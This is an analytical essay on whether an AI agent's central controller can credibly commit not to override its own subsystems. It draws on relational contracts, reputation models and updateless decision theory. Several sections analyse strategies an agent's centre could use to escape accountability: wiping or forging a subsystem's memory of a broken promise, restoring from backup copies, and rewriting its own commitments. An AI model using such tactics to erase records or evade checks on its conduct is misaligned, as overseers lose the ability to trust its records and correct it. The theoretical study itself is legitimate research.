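An undo cost can be too high. Suppose again that half of the bad proposals would do 2 units of harm and half would do 6. With an undo cost of 3 per override, the centre allows the milder ones and overrides the others. Nine in ten of the subsystem's proposals are carried out, so it expects +0.1 and keeps making them. The centre averages 4.8 − 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 4.3. It would average only 4.0 with a device it could never escape. Elster saw a similar trade-off in rules for amending constitutions. A constitution that is too hard to amend may prevent sensible changes in an emergency, but one that is too easy to amend no longer restrains anyone.

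The subsystem may not know exactly how much the centre would lose by undoing the device. Let r be the probability it gives to the centre having an easy way out. With the original numbers, this doubt affects the subsystem just as if the centre overrode a share r of bad proposals, so it will make a proposal as long as r is at most 0.625. A doubtful device can therefore be good enough, but only because the subsystem has a fair amount to gain. If making a proposal reduced its payoff by 3.9 instead of 3.5, it would make one only if r was at most 0.125. If the centre is getting better at rewriting code, the subsystem also has reason to raise r over time, because escaping a device that would reduce the centre's payoff by 6 today might later reduce it by less than 4.

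## Can repeated dealings make the agent's restraint self-enforcing?

In a single round of the worked example, the centre will escape any device whose undo cost is below 4. But a centre and a subsystem may work together for many rounds, and the subsystem can stop making proposals if the centre breaks its promise not to override it. The centre would then lose everything it would have gained from later proposals. A promise backed by the threat of this loss is a relational contract. Levin (2002), in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, calls such a contract self-enforcing if it describes an equilibrium of the repeated game, meaning that neither side could do better by departing from it.

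### Authority on loan

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) applied this idea to delegation in *Informal Authority in Organizations*. They assumed that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, whatever the organisation chart shows. Subordinates' decision rights are therefore "loaned, not owned". A firm can hand over formal authority by selling the unit, but inside the firm a boss can only promise to approve what the subordinate proposes.

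In their model, the subordinate decides how hard to search for projects and dislikes the effort. A project can be good or bad for either side, so one the subordinate likes may harm the boss. As in the worked example, the promise of approval encourages the subordinate to search, but the boss is tempted to reject a harmful proposal once it arrives. If the boss does so, the subordinate stops believing the promise, and the two return to centralised control, under which the boss approves only what suits the boss.

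Let D be the boss's average result per period under delegation, C the average under centralised control, and T the loss that the boss would avoid by rejecting the worst proposal. If the boss multiplies value by γ for each period of delay, the total loss from a broken promise is γ(D − C) + γ²(D − C) + …, and the boss keeps the promise if

T ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × (D − C).

The average surplus, D − C, determines whether the boss wants to delegate. Whether the boss can be trusted to do so also depends on T, which comes from the single worst case.

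In the worked example, D is 4.0, C is 0 and T is 4, so the centre keeps its promise if γ is at least 0.5. Now suppose a bad proposal does 12 units of harm instead of 4, and a good one brings in 8 instead of 6. The average is still 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 12 = 4.0, so delegation is worth as much as before. But the centre now gains 12 by overriding a bad proposal, so γ has to be at least 0.75.

An agent whose parts interact many times a second might easily pass this test. With γ at 0.99, the future is worth 396 to the centre, so it would break its promise only to stop a proposal that would do more harm than that. However, γ also has to reflect the chance that the relationship will end. If the centre has a 50% chance of replacing the subsystem after each round, γ cannot exceed 0.5, however patient the centre is. And if both sides know which round will be the last, the centre will override a bad proposal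 in that round, so the subsystem won't make one. The centre then has nothing to gain later by keeping its promise in the round before, and by the same reasoning the promise fails in every round.

A more capable centre is also harder to trust, because it has less to lose by breaking a promise. If it could earn 1 per round afterwards by working out plans itself, the minimum γ would rise from 0.5 to 0.57. If it could earn 3, the minimum would be 0.8.

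The centre can make its promise easier to keep by promising less. In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) studied a principal whose power to commit comes from repeated dealings, and found that the best arrangement is often to let the agent make any decision below some threshold. Suppose again that half of the bad proposals would do 2 units of harm and half would do 6. A promise to carry out every proposal then requires γ to be at least 0.6. If the centre instead promises to override only the more harmful ones, the subsystem still expects +0.1 from a proposal, the centre's average rises to 4.6, and γ needs to be only about 0.3. But the subsystem must be able to tell how harmful a proposal was, or the centre could pass off any override as a permitted one.

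### What the boss knows

Baker and colleagues compared a boss who is informed about a proposal when deciding on it with one who is not. Better information affects the quality of the decision and, they pointed out, the temptation to break the promise. An uninformed boss is in the same position as a centre that carries out proposals without looking at them.

The higher-stakes version of the worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the centre sees either nothing, everything, or an alarm that goes off for every bad proposal and a quarter of the good ones. Half of the proposals that set off the alarm are then bad.

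| What the centre sees | Value of the least promising proposal | Minimum γ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4 | None (no reason to override) |
| The alarm | 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 12 = −2 | 0.33 |
| Everything | −12 | 0.75 |

A centre that can read its subsystems at will is normally in the last row, where a promise is hardest to keep.

Information about a subsystem's options can also help. *The Burden of Past Promises* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2014) models an owner who benefits from delegating only if the employee chooses the owner's preferred project, but who cannot see whether that project was available. Under the best relational contract, the firm becomes more rigid over time and its profits decline. A centre that could see its subsystem's options would not face that problem.

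### Letting bygones be bygones

The calculations so far assume that the subsystem would stop working for good if the centre broke its promise. But both sides would then be better off resuming cooperation, since the centre would again average 4.0 per round and the subsystem 0.5. If the centre expected the subsystem to forgive it, the centre would have no reason to keep its promise.

Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, examined this problem for a firm whose workers all quit if it cheats one of them. Earlier economists had thought that the threat would be weaker if the firm could secretly settle with each worker in turn. Ali and colleagues proved that it need not be when one principal deals with many agents who can talk to each other. Their solution is a period of penance, in which the principal might pay wages and get no work in return. The injured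 side benefits from this punishment, so it has no reason to offer better terms.

In the worked example with γ at 0.8, cooperation from the next round onwards is worth 20 to the centre, measured in that round. After an override, the subsystem could refuse to resume making proposals until the centre handed over something worth 5, such as a block of computing time. The centre would agree, since it would still be 15 better off than with no proposals. Handing over 5 in the next round counts as a loss of 4 now, which cancels the centre's gain from the override. This works only if the subsystem can keep what it receives.

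### Erasing the memory of a breach

These economists were writing about people and firms, where subordinates remember a broken promise and decide for themselves how to respond. A boss can do little to change that memory or response, but a centre that can rewrite its subsystems might be able to change both. The rest of the argument is therefore an inference from the economists' models that they did not draw themselves.

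The centre could remove the subsystem's disposition to withhold proposals. If this did no damage, the subsystem would become a fixed routine and the centre would need no promise, just as it would need none if it rewrote the subsystem's goals. The promise matters when the disposition is so closely tied to the subsystem's ability to plan that the centre cannot safely remove it.

Memory may be easier to erase, and being able to erase it can leave the centre worse off. Suppose wiping the subsystem's record of an override lowers the centre's payoff by 0.5. Breaking its promise gains the centre 4, for a net gain of 3.5, so it will override every bad proposal, however much it values the future. The subsystem can predict this without remembering past overrides, so it will make no proposals, even if the centre has never broken its promise or wiped a record.

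The closest formal parallel is *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023), which models firms that can delete their bad reviews. Honest firms always supply high quality and never delete anything. Opportunistic firms can erase a period's record for less than it would cost them to supply high quality. Each consumer sees the surviving record but not how much is missing, so a short, clean record might belong to a new firm or to an old one that has deleted most of its record.

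Pei proved that an opportunistic firm that can delete its reviews still has a reason to build up a good record, but that doing so takes too long to be worth much. If firms last long enough, the opportunistic firm's average lifetime payoff is close to what it would get if consumers never trusted it, even if most firms are honest. A subsystem whose memory the centre can edit is in much the same position as these consumers, because it can learn little from a record of ten kept promises if the centre could have deleted ninety broken ones. If anything, its position is worse, because the centre can also forge memories, while Pei's firms cannot forge reviews.

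One response is to distrust anybody without a history. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, considered online communities in which people can escape a bad reputation by changing their names. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to put up with poor treatment for a while, because anyone who changes names must then go through it again. This is wasteful when the newcomer is honest, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes.

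A subsystem that found its memory empty could likewise demand dues from the centre. With γ at 0.8, dues of 5 would be enough to remove the centre's incentive to wipe the subsystem's memory. The centre would also have to pay them at the start, when it had done nothing wrong, reducing the value of the relationship from 20 to 15. The scheme would fail if the centre could plant a false memory of having paid. Friedman and Resnick's alternative was to give each person one permanent identifier per community. An agent's equivalent would be a log of overrides that the centre could not alter, which requires something outside the centre's control.

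The centre's memory of its own past overrides would probably not make it restrain itself. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, used memory of past lapses to explain how people keep resolutions that nobody enforces. A dieter, for example, may refuse a dessert for fear that eating it would lead them to conclude that the diet is hopeless. The explanation depends on imperfect recall, because people who remembered exactly why they gave in would learn nothing about themselves from the lapse. A centre that can read its own code already knows what it will do, so an override would teach it nothing. Bénabou and Tirole also found that self-serving distortions of memory weaken such rules, and a centre able to edit its own records could distort them as much as it liked.

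### Witnesses

Erasure is harder if other subsystems have seen the breach. Levin compared firms that make separate promises to each worker with firms whose workers all withdraw their effort if the firm cheats any of them. A joint promise has to satisfy only one condition, on the total of all the relationships, so a relationship in which the firm has plenty to lose can support one in which it has too little. Suppose the centre deals in every round with two subsystems, the original one and one with the higher stakes, and γ is 0.7. It would break a separate promise to the second, because keeping that promise requires a γ of at least 0.75. If both subsystems would stop work after any breach, the centre could gain at most 4 + 12 = 16 by overriding them in one round and would lose 8 in every later round. The joint promise therefore requires a γ of only about 0.67, so the centre would keep it.

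The gain is larger if the subsystems take turns. Suppose there are ten subsystems like the original, each making a proposal every tenth round. If only the cheated subsystem stops work, the centre loses nothing until that subsystem's next turn, so it keeps its promise only if γ is at least 0.93, whereas 0.5 is enough if all ten stop. Suppose also that each subsystem does routine work in every round, worth more than 0.5 to the centre, and would stop that too. To prevent this, the centre would have to wipe all ten memories before the next round. That would reduce its payoff by 0.5 per subsystem, or 5 in total, which is more than the 4 it saves by the override.

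The subsystems that witness an override need to have something at stake. Levin's workers respond to the mistreatment of a colleague because they take it as a sign of how the firm will treat them. A subsystem would not respond to the override of another if it were a fixed routine or shared the centre's goal.

The subsystems also need to find out about an override. Levin observed that firms can encourage joint enforcement by letting employees mix, and that Microsoft did the opposite when it barred its long-serving temporary workers from company social clubs and basketball courts. A centre that carries the messages between its subsystems can go further by blocking or falsifying reports of an override. Medieval merchants dealt with rulers who had comparable power over their property. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a chapter on merchant guilds, begins with the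 problem that a state strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to seize it. A guild could order its members to boycott a city, and the ruler could not erase their memory of why they had left.

Joint enforcement also has a drawback. Levin found that promises to a whole workforce are hard to adjust when circumstances change, because any misunderstanding can destroy trust throughout the firm. This could be a serious problem for an agent that modifies itself often. If the centre repaired a real fault in one subsystem, the others might mistake the repair for a forbidden rewrite and stop work.

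### The cost of rebuilding

Even without witnesses, the centre may hold back because a subsystem that has lost trust in it is hard to replace. *Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník, 2006) models a manager who can give orders but needs a worker to carry them out. The manager can threaten to dismiss a disobedient worker, but the threat is credible only if finding and training a replacement costs less than the expected benefit. Workers who are costly to replace therefore get more freedom, even if they know no more than the manager. In a national survey of American organisations, Marino and colleagues found that workers had more autonomy where they were costly to replace and where they had good prospects elsewhere.

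Patience favours the subordinate's independence in the model by Baker and colleagues, because a patient boss has more reason to keep a promise not to interfere. It has the opposite effect in the model by Marino and colleagues, where a patient worker has more reason to obey an order and keep the job. Marino and colleagues explained that their model suits decisions the boss needs the subordinate to implement, while the other suits decisions the boss can implement alone. A centre that can carry out a plan by itself is therefore closer to the boss in the model by Baker and colleagues. If only the subsystem has the necessary skill, it has some of the protection of a worker who is hard to replace.

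In the worked example, suppose the centre can replace a subsystem that has stopped work with a new one in the next round. With γ at 0.8, the prospect of having to do so deters an override only if the replacement reduces the centre's payoff by at least 5. The loss might be that large if the subsystem acquired its skill through long training and its record of past overrides was stored in the same parameters, so that the centre could not remove the record without damaging the skill. But a backup copy would remove this protection, because the centre could restore the subsystem as it was just before the override, with its skill intact and no memory of the breach. The centre would lose only what the subsystem had learned since the copy was made, which might be very little.

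The subsystem may not know whether such a copy exists. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a one-off contract in which only the principal knows how tempting it will be to break it. In its example, a company borrows from an investor, who can seize the company's assets if it doesn't repay. If the investor knows the assets are worth at least 0.75, the company can credibly offer 50% interest, attract an investment of 0.5 and gain 0.25. If the investor knows they are worth only 0.39, the company can credibly offer at most 30% and gains 0.21. If the investor cannot see what the assets are worth, and they might be worth as little as 0.39, every company gains 0.21, whatever its assets are worth.

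Li concluded that disclosure helps only if it rules out the worst case. This result assumes that the investor can respond to slightly worse terms by investing slightly less. The subsystem in the worked example either makes a proposal or doesn't, so it can tolerate some doubt, as it could with a precommitment device. A subsystem that could vary its effort would be closer to Li's investor, and a centre with no backup might then gain nothing from lacking one unless it could prove that it had none.

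## Would an updateless agent keep its promise without any device?

Precommitment devices and repeated dealings both give the centre something to lose if it overrides a bad proposal. An updateless agent would not need this incentive, because it follows whichever policy was best according to its prior, meaning the beliefs it held before it learned that the proposal was bad. It doesn't reconsider which act is best after learning this.

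### Paying after losing the toss

The usual illustration comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that reliably predicts people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid after tails. You first hear of the game when Omega tells you the coin landed tails, so it is too late to sign a contract that would penalise you for refusing.

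At that point, paying seems only to lose the agent $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent pays. Dai imagined an AI that knows its own source code and receives an input containing all its memories and observations. The AI considers what would follow from each response its code could give to that input. Any other program that runs the same code, or something logically equivalent, on the same input will give the same response, and Omega's prediction can come from such a program. The AI then chooses the response with the best average result over all the worlds it originally thought possible, weighting each world by its original probability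 even if the input has ruled that world out.

Dai wrote the mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If it is disposed to pay, it ends up with nothing in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it is disposed to refuse, it has $100 in both. With these sums, paying remains the better policy as long as Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time.

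An updateless agent can still use evidence. In another of Dai's examples, the AI has to predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn containing five red and five white ones. Even if the AI chooses its policy before the first draw, the best policy is to give the proportion of red balls left in the urn, which is also the answer from ordinary updating. The two methods differ only when a response to one observation affects what happens in worlds where the agent observes something else.

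### The updateless centre

This can happen in the worked example. A centre that receives a bad proposal loses 4 by carrying it out, and the gain that justifies the loss comes from other cases, in which the proposal is good. According to the centre's prior, never overriding is worth 4.0 and overriding every bad proposal is worth 0. Of these two policies, an updateless centre would choose the first and accept the loss of 4 when it came. It would do so even in a single round with no penalty for overriding. (Nesov and Dai did not discuss subsystems, so this application is an inference.)

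The same centre would override a fixed routine, because overriding is then worth 4.8 and restraint only 4.0. An updateless centre therefore refrains from overriding a subsystem only if its policy influences what the subsystem does, and not out of any general respect for the subsystem's decisions or its own word.

The centre doesn't have to be certain that its policy influences the subsystem. Suppose it cannot tell whether it faces a fixed routine or a subsystem that anticipates its policy. Restraint is worth 4.0 in either case, while overriding is worth 4.8 against the routine and 0 against the subsystem that anticipates it. Restraint is therefore the better policy if the probability of facing the anticipating subsystem is more than one in six. The subsystem may also make mistakes. If it makes a proposal whenever it predicts restraint, its predictions have to be right only about 55% of the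 time for restraint to be worthwhile.

But a subsystem may be unable to read the centre's code and have only a general opinion of how centres behave. If that opinion would be the same whatever this centre's policy was, restraint would not bring the centre any more proposals, so even an updateless centre would override the bad ones. A subsystem that understood this would make no proposals. Being updateless is therefore not enough to make the centre trustworthy when subsystems cannot tell what its policy is.

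The centre may also have a better policy than the one it announced. If the subsystem is willing to break even, overriding 62.5% of bad proposals is worth 4.5, so an updateless centre that can randomise would prefer that policy. It would follow the policy even when the random draw required it to carry out a proposal it knew was bad. But if it had promised never to override, it would be breaking that promise. An updateless centre follows whichever policy is best from the prior, so a subsystem should work out what that policy is and ignore any announcement that differs from it.

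### Resolute choice and the toxin puzzle

Well before Dai, the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a similar idea called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best as a whole and carries it out, even at a stage where departing from it would bring more. It normally has to adopt the plan beforehand, so it is not obvious what it should do if it first hears of Omega's game after the toss. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best, even if it had no plan beforehand. The difference hardly matters for the centre in the worked example, because the centre knows the whole set-up before the subsystem acts.

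*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) presents the best-known test of resoluteness. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by morning. You are then free to change your mind. You would gladly be ill for a day to earn a million dollars, but by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you can foresee that you will not drink, it is hard to see how you can intend to.

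The rules forbid the usual workarounds, such as hiring a hypnotist or signing away your fortune if you fail to drink. Promising yourself that you will drink would help only if you were unusual in never releasing yourself from such promises. Kavka concluded that people cannot choose their intentions any more than they can choose their beliefs. An intention depends on reasons for the act, and here the only good reasons are for intending to drink, not for drinking.

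An ordinary centre has the same difficulty, because it has an excellent reason to intend restraint but will have no reason to show it once a bad proposal arrives. McClennen and David Gauthier rejected this reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that, in their view, a rational agent follows whichever method of deliberation serves it best overall. Someone who always chooses the best available act will miss the million, so the better method is to plan to drink and then do so.

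Many philosophers find that conclusion hard to accept. They widely agree that a rational person should sometimes stick to a plan despite temptation, for example by not spending this month's pension contribution, but they don't agree about whether to drink the toxin. Michael Bratman's account of planning helps to explain the difference. He gave weight to whether agents will later regret abandoning a plan. Someone who keeps spending their pension contributions will probably regret it, but someone who has received the million and poured away the toxin has nothing to regret. In a single round of the worked example, a centre that overrode a bad proposal would not regret it either, so a test based on regret would give it little reason to hold back.

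There is also some doubt about whether resolute choice is possible. According to Verbeek, Elster thought that preferring one option to another means choosing it when both are on offer. On that definition nobody can choose against their preferences, which is why Elster thought Odysseus needed the rope. This is less of an obstacle for an artificial agent. A programmer could write a procedure that finds the best policy from a fixed prior, looks up what that policy prescribes for the present case and does it. Elster might say that such an agent prefers to carry out bad proposals, but the subsystem could rely on it just as well.

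Even a resolute agent may not do everything it promised. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) examines a game in which one player decides whether to accept a contract and a resolute player plans beforehand whether to comply with it or exploit it. Planning to exploit the contract backfires if it makes the first player reject it, but does at least as well as full compliance if the first player would accept anyway. The paper concludes that resoluteness can rule out severe exploitation but that full compliance may still require outside incentives. The centre that overrides 62.5% of bad proposals is in much the same position, since it overrides as many as it can without losing the subsystem's cooperation.

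### Would it leave its own rule alone?

An updateless centre can still rewrite itself, so the subsystem also has to consider whether the centre will remain updateless. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport studied this question in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They call an agent at the moment of a single decision an agent-moment. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so that they repeat through time as tiles repeat across a floor.

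Earlier work on tiling mostly concerned agents that act only on what they can prove, and it ran into the "Löbian obstacle". Löb's theorem implies that a consistent and reasonably powerful system of logic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that relies on such a system has trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues looked for positive results for those agents, and described their proofs as sketches.

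In their model, a policy gives an action for every possible observation, including the agent's memories. Some actions modify the agent by changing what it will do in response to other observations. Each of these has a harmless double that looks identical from outside. For example, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron or merely pretend to. A policy's *effective policy* replaces each self-modification with its harmless double and directly includes the changes the self-modification would have made. It produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

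The main assumption, called policy fairness, is that the agent's expected result depends only on its effective policy, meaning what it does or would do, and not on how it arrives at that behaviour. Punishing an agent for being written in one programming language rather than another would violate this assumption.

The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, a version in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Take any policy π that includes self-modification, and call its effective policy eff(π). Both produce the same outward behaviour, so by policy fairness

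expected result of π = expected result of eff(π).

For every self-modifying policy, there is therefore one without self-modification that is just as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Because policy fairness allows the environment to respond to the agent's policy, this result covers a case that Everitt and colleagues' theorem on stable goals leaves out. A subsystem that makes proposals only if it expects restraint is a fair environment in this sense. If restraint is the best policy from the centre's prior, the centre gains nothing by planning to rewrite itself after seeing a bad proposal. A plan to remove its restraint at that point has the same effective policy as a plan to override the subsystem, which would make no proposals in either case.

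However, "does not strictly prefer" allows for indifference, so the centre may be equally willing to replace its updateless reasoning with a simple rule that produces the same behaviour. The rule and the reasoning might also differ in situations to which the centre's prior assigns zero probability, and the theorem does not imply that the centre would care which response it has there. If those situations did arise, the subsystem could not count on the centre's restraint.

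The theorem also does not show that a subsystem can verify the centre's policy. If the subsystem cannot do so, policy fairness may fail. Suppose it cannot follow the centre's updateless reasoning but can see whether the centre's override routine still exists. A centre that deletes the routine and one that decides never to use it have the same effective policy, but only the first would receive proposals. An updateless centre would then strictly prefer to modify itself by deleting the routine, which would serve as a precommitment device.

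### When the agent fails to coordinate with itself

Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with their first theorem, because no real agent could work out its response to every possible observation all at once. A more realistic agent has to decide some things as they come up, without knowing in advance exactly what it will decide later. UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, is closer to this because it chooses only its response to the present observation, although it still judges that response using its prior.

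An updateless agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone offers it a red and a green button, lets it choose, erases its memory of the choice, and tells it that it is now choosing for the second time. The agent knows that it will receive $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Pressing green both times is best. But if the agent thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red the other time, it does better to press red this time.

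The second theorem rules out such cases by assumption. It assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good as the agent's own action when the agent considers it separately. With this assumption and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer to modify itself either. Demski and colleagues admitted that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the agent's trust in itself rests only on an unjustified belief that its decisions are good.

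The centre in the worked example could run into a coordination problem of this kind. Suppose that half of the bad proposals waste memory and half waste energy, and that they are otherwise the same. The subsystem will tolerate overrides of either kind but not both, so the centre averages 4.4 if it overrides one kind, 4.0 if it overrides neither and 0 if it overrides both. A UDT 1.0 centre considering a proposal that wastes memory has to guess how it would treat one that wastes energy. If it is more than about 92% sure that it would carry out the energy-wasting proposal, it does best by overriding the memory-wasting one. It might reason in the same way about a proposal that wastes energy, and its confidence that it would carry out the other kind would then lead it to override both and receive no proposals. This centre would have a reason to modify itself to choose its whole policy at once.

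The third theorem replaces the coordination assumption with several more detailed ones. Each self-modification may change the response to only one observation. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, but not what UDT 1.0 will then recommend. It must nevertheless not underestimate how good its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They called the limits on self-modification severe and said that the result relied heavily on an agent's ability to reason about itself. A real centre would therefore fall some way short of meeting the theorem's assumptions.

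### A policy based on a bad prior

These theorems also measure every policy by the agent's prior, which may be wrong. Suppose the centre was certain from the start that one proposal in five would be bad and chose never to override, but 70% are in fact bad. The subsystem keeps making proposals because the centre carries them all out, and the centre gets an average of 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.0 per round. An ordinary centre with the same mistaken belief would override each bad proposal when it saw it, so the subsystem would stop making proposals and the centre would get 0. The updateless centre keeps losing 1.0 per round because it still judges the policy by its prior, under which the policy is worth 4.0 per round and the losses are bad luck.

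It could have avoided this if its prior had allowed for the possibility. Suppose it had started with equal probability on rates of 20% and 70%. If seven of the first ten proposals were bad, ordinary updating would make the higher rate more than 99% likely. A policy that considered this record could then stop protecting the subsystem's proposals. Considering only the next round, restraint stops being worthwhile once the higher rate is more than 80% likely.

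Making the promise depend on the record need not weaken it, as a variant of counterfactual mugging by Demski and colleagues helps to show. Omega asks for $10 or offers $100, depending on the toss of a coin that may be biased, and first shows you several earlier tosses. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the chance of the losing side is above 10/11. If Omega averages over everything you might have seen, you should ignore the tosses and pay. Under UDT, you should update on a piece of information exactly when the predictor also takes it into account.

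If the subsystem in the worked example can see the record of past proposals before it spends its 3.5, the centre can let its policy depend on that record without discouraging proposals it wants. But the policy must not depend too heavily on whether the current proposal is bad, which neither side knows until the subsystem has spent its resources.

Deciding in general which information to use is harder. An agent that acts on what it learns can respond to the facts, but others may then exploit it or be less willing to cooperate with it. The agent cannot avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. The problem also affects mathematical knowledge. Omega could use a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and an agent that worked out the digit and acted on it would lose the benefit of having been willing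 to pay.

Defenders of updatelessness reply that an agent can learn whatever it likes, as long as it responds as its earlier self would have wanted. Even so, critics can object that the earlier self has to choose those responses with very little knowledge. Different agents may also start with different priors and choose policies that conflict. One suggested compromise is to update on the results of calculations but not on observations, though it is disputed whether there is a sharp line between the two.

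Such a clash could occur in the worked example if both parts were updateless. The centre would prefer to override half of the bad proposals, which gives it 4.4 and the subsystem 0.1. The subsystem would prefer no overrides, which gives the centre 4.0 and the subsystem 0.5. Each could gain by committing first and leaving the other to adapt. But if the centre committed to its preferred policy and the subsystem committed to making proposals only to a centre that never overrides, the subsystem would make no proposals and both would get 0. Two ordinary parts would also get 0, so updatelessness would not help in this case.

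### Keeping an open mind

Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) gives two more reasons to doubt that an agent should follow its first prior forever. In one, Omega returns every week to ask the agent for another $100 because of the same lost coin toss. If the toss had gone the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. Under UDT, the agent should keep paying forever, but Demski suspected that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for helping a world that never existed.

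In the other example, the agent's prior assigned a 50% chance to being born in a world of lizards that greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. The agent was in fact born on Earth, but if the lizards' reward is large enough, UDT will still refuse to pay Omega there, for the sake of a reward that only the lizards could have given. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, but a broad prior is likely to contain many strange possibilities like this one.

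Demski considered a principle called Eventual Learning, under which an agent is updateless about recent information but eventually accepts every fact as settled. Demski did not fully endorse the principle and used it mainly to show how easily UDT can refuse to learn, but it would suit the worked example well. The centre has to disregard what it knows about a proposal only until it has carried the proposal out. It could then add the result to its record and revise its policy for later rounds. If it took a minute to deal with a proposal and a day to accept new facts, it could keep its promise and still discover that 70% of proposals were bad.

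Another response is to let the agent change its prior. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, is about agents that had never thought of some possibility. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan when it becomes aware of the possibility. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with, given what it can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that would have been best under that prior, as far as its past actions still allow.

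Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. The other driver can predict her policy and will swerve if she is certain to drive straight, so an updateless Alice plans to drive straight. Then the other driver fails to swerve, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. If she now thinks she should have given this more than a 10% chance from the start, the open-minded policy is to swerve.

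But a sane driver who knows that Alice is open-minded can drive straight on to give her this idea. She will swerve and get −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 against the same driver. Macé and colleagues showed that an agent cannot always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They preferred following the revised prior, arguing that a closed mind leads to clearly bad results when the original prior omits something important.

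An open-minded centre could stop losing 1.0 per round once it realised that far more proposals might be bad than it had thought possible. It would not be entitled to override a proposal just for being bad, since its prior already gave this a probability of 0.2. But the subsystem might worry that the centre would look for new possibilities only when it wanted an excuse. With the original numbers, the subsystem will tolerate this as long as the centre finds an excuse for no more than 62.5% of bad proposals. A closed-minded policy may also be easier for others to predict, as Macé and colleagues pointed out, which would make it a more effective commitment.

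### Rational choice or prior commitment?

Many philosophers reject theories of this kind because of what the theories recommend in extreme cases. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, discusses a case in which you must open one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will shower your home with glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to choose the right-hand box, and would have left the box empty if it had expected you to choose the left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, recommends opening the box with the bomb, because an agent with that policy will almost always find the box empty and avoid the cleaning.

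Schmied suggested that people could accept such recommendations more easily if nobody described them as rational choices. Almost everyone agrees that binding yourself in advance can be useful, so an agent could make one "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed itself to doing. Schmied calls the study of what this requires "commitment theory", and leaves the question of which act is rational at the time to ordinary decision theory. Its practical advice is the same as functional decision theory's. Schmied still thought that functional decision theory was closer to the truth, and offered the new description mainly to help the two sides agree on what to do.

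The centre can make exceptions more easily than the agent in the bomb case. The predictor in that case responds to what the agent would do in exactly that situation, so making an exception for the bomb would defeat the policy. The subsystem in the worked example responds to how often the centre will override it. If one proposal in a thousand would be disastrous, the centre could adopt a policy of always overriding those, and the subsystem's expected result would fall by only 0.004. An updateless centre would therefore have to carry out a disastrous proposal only if it had failed to allow for such proposals when choosing its policy.

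It makes no difference to the subsystem whether the centre's restraint is rational or merely the result of an earlier commitment, so long as the subsystem can predict it. An ordinary agent, though, has to make the commitment at some particular time. If the subsystem had already spent its 3.5 by then, the centre would gain nothing by promising to carry out that proposal and would have no reason to include that proposal in its commitment. The commitment also has to govern the centre's decisions about rewriting itself. A centre that was updateless about proposals but judged changes to its own code in the ordinary way would delete its commitment as soon as it saw a bad proposal, if it lost less than 4 by doing so.

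## Can part of an agent be put beyond its own reach?

An updateless centre keeps its promise because of how it reasons, so the subsystem has to know something about that reasoning before it can rely on the promise. With an architectural boundary, the subsystem only has to know how the agent is built, because a centre with no means of overriding can't override, whatever it wants or believes. In the worked example, such a centre carries out every proposal and averages 4.0, the same as a centre that keeps its promise.

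An agent's centre can override a subsystem by reversing its decisions or rewriting its code, so the boundary has to cover both the subsystem and the process that turns its proposals into actions. Even then, a centre that controls what the subsystem observes could steer its proposals without changing its code.

### Rules, software and outside custody

Saying that an agent cannot change part of itself can mean different things. The agent may have a rule against the change, its software may block the change, or the part may be in hardware or under someone else's control.

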